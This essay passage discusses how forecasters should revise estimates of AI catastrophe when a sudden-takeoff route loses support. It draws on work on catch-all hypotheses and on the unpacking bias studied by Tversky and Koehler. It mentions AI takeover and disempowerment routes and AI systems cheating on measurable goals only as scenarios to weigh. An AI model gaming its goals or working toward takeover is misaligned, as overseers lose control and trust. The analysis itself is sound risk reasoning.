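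Readers should therefore keep a separate track record for each person, instead of treating everyone who worries about AI as one forecaster. They should also rely less on trust as they come to understand an argument for themselves. If a reader has checked every step of a gradual story, a logical mistake in a paper about sudden takeoff gives them little reason to doubt that story.

### Routes described after another has failed

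The hardest case to judge is a new route that people describe just after an old one has lost support. Critics suspect that defenders added it to keep their total probability from falling, while defenders answer that they have simply kept thinking. Both may be right. How the total should change depends on whether the defenders had already reserved any probability for routes they had not yet thought of.

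Suppose the defenders had given 30 per cent to the sudden route, 6 per cent to a gradual route, 4 per cent to a catch-all for undescribed catastrophes, and 60 per cent to safety. If the sudden route is ruled out, the gradual route rises to 8.6 per cent and the catch-all to 5.7, so the total probability of catastrophe is 14.3 per cent. Someone then describes a new route that seems to account for half of the catch-all. The new route and the catch-all now get about 2.9 per cent each, and the total stays at 14.3. The defenders know more about the kind of catastrophe they were worried about, but they have no new reason to think one is likely.

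Suppose they had no catch-all. After the sudden route fails, they give 14.3 per cent to the gradual route and 85.7 per cent to safety. They then think of a new route, give it 10 per cent, and shrink everything else in proportion, which raises the total to 23 per cent. If they do this twice more, the total reaches 37.5 per cent, close to the original 40, although they have observed nothing new. Critics of the longer list object to this pattern, which someone could produce in good faith.

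If finding a convincing new route to catastrophe would raise the total probability, searching for one and failing should lower it. Suppose the total is 14 per cent, a year's search has an even chance of success, and success would raise the total to 18 per cent. A year without success should then lower it to 10 per cent, because the average of the two possible results must equal today's estimate. People who raise their total with every new route but never lower it after a year without one are updating inconsistently.

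### How big should the catch-all be?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all. The term goes back to Abner Shimony in 1970 and originally covered every possibility a person has not thought of, including ways for things to go well. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) describes the usual complaint that people who know nothing about the possibilities they are missing have no basis for choosing a probability. Some philosophers therefore refuse to give the catch-all a definite value. De Canson argues that the complaint fails, and that becoming aware of a new possibility means learning to distinguish things that one's earlier view had lumped together.

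The total depends on the probability initially given to unknown catastrophes. Suppose the sudden route has 30 per cent, the gradual route has 10, and the remaining 60 is divided between safety and a catch-all for unknown catastrophes. If the sudden route is then ruled out, the total probability of catastrophe is about 16 per cent if the catch-all started at 1 per cent, and about 29 per cent if it started at 10. Someone who can't choose between those starting figures should report the whole range.

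Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Grant and Quiggin to base the catch-all on how often a person has overlooked possibilities before. By that standard, the catch-all for AI risk should probably be fairly large, since the founding texts of the proxy and disempowerment routes date from 2019 and 2025, after the sudden route was well known. But people have also overlooked ways to survive, such as rival AI systems that keep one another in check. A larger catch-all should therefore include good surprises as well as bad ones, and it need not raise the total probability.

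Sometimes a new scenario should take its probability from an existing route rather than from the catch-all. De Canson imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it must be either a novel or poetry. They divide an existing possibility if they realise that the poetry might be in prose or in verse, but add a new one if they realise that the book might be short stories. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) also separates working out how a new possibility fits among the old ones from deciding how probable it is. If Critch's production web is a version of the proxy route, as Christiano thought, its probability should come out of the proxy route's share.

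A new idea can still justify a higher total if it changes how the old possibilities compare. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. This makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary warm friendship, because a party would explain what he saw without an affair. Steele and Stefánsson use cases like this to reject the rule that becoming aware of a new possibility should always leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged.

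Kulveit and colleagues may have supplied an idea of this kind, because AI that ends institutions' need for people would also make misaligned systems more dangerous. Someone who had never considered this could reasonably raise the probability of the proxy route relative to safety, as well as assign some probability to the disempowerment route. But they should explain the connection, because a new scenario doesn't by itself make an existing one more likely.

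New observations can also justify a higher total probability. If people describe a route in which AI systems cheat on measurable goals, and researchers later find more cheating than they expected, the findings are evidence for that route even if people described it late in the debate.

A large enough surprise might even justify discarding the old probabilities and starting again. Schipper (2025), an economist, models people who have some doubt about their original probabilities and may abandon them when they notice a new possibility. Someone who had pictured AI only as the work of a single inventor with a secret program might reasonably do this on learning how modern AI companies work. They should then reconsider every route and every defence, since it would be unfair to reconsider only the dangers.

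### Why a longer list feels more likely

Describing a possibility in more detail tends to make it seem more probable, which makes these updates harder to judge intuitively. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory of this "unpacking" effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, one group put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 to cancer and 33 to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent.

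One explanation is that people take a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that number of children. The digit could not be a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. When the list had two diagnoses and "none of the above", doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. When the list had three more diagnoses, doctors gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, and their estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 to 16 per cent. In a second experiment,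 four groups of doctors each estimated the probability of a different outcome for a heart attack patient. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 per cent.

The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students gave the same patient a 78 per cent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21 per cent chance of dying, for a total of 99 per cent. The question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe also has two possible answers, so a direct estimate may be less prone to inflation than a sum of estimates for separate routes.

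Considering the parts separately can make estimates more accurate or less. Natural causes account for roughly nine in ten American deaths, so the people who considered the parts were closer to the truth. But the doctors who judged one outcome at a time all overestimated how often it occurs. A detailed list can remind people of real dangers they had forgotten or lead them to give too much weight to whatever it mentions, and the estimates alone don't show which has happened.

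Later studies found that unpacking does not always raise estimates. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students how likely various everyday possibilities were, such as that a cheerful girl who loves stuffed animals hates some kinds of pets. Naming a typical example had no reliable effect. Naming an unlikely one, such as horses, lowered the average estimate from 56 to 45 per cent. A list of strange AI scenarios could similarly make a reader think catastrophe less likely, even though each extra scenario can only add to the true total probability.

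More recent results are mixed too. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that breaking travel emissions into parts raised people's estimates, but only when they answered in percentages, not tonnes. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated experiments on a related effect, in which the number of categories a question suggests influences the answer. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* records their outcome as mixed, with support for most of the original findings but weaker effects.

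People probably underestimate the catch-all for unknown routes most, since it has no details by definition. Brenner and Koehler (1999) explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that people see less support for several alternatives when they are lumped together. Someone may therefore reserve too little probability for unknown routes, then give a newly described route more than they had set aside for all of them.

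Unpacking the risk into separate routes can also keep the total probability from falling when it should. When the sudden route loses support, people write about gradual ones in greater detail. A reader may correctly lower the probability of the sudden route but then raise the others just because they have become easier to picture, so the total hardly moves. One safeguard is to estimate the total both directly and by adding the routes and subtracting their overlaps, before and after the new evidence. If the direct estimate falls from 40 to 24 per cent while the sum stays at 40, the sum is too high unless the reader can find an observation that made the gradual routes more likely.
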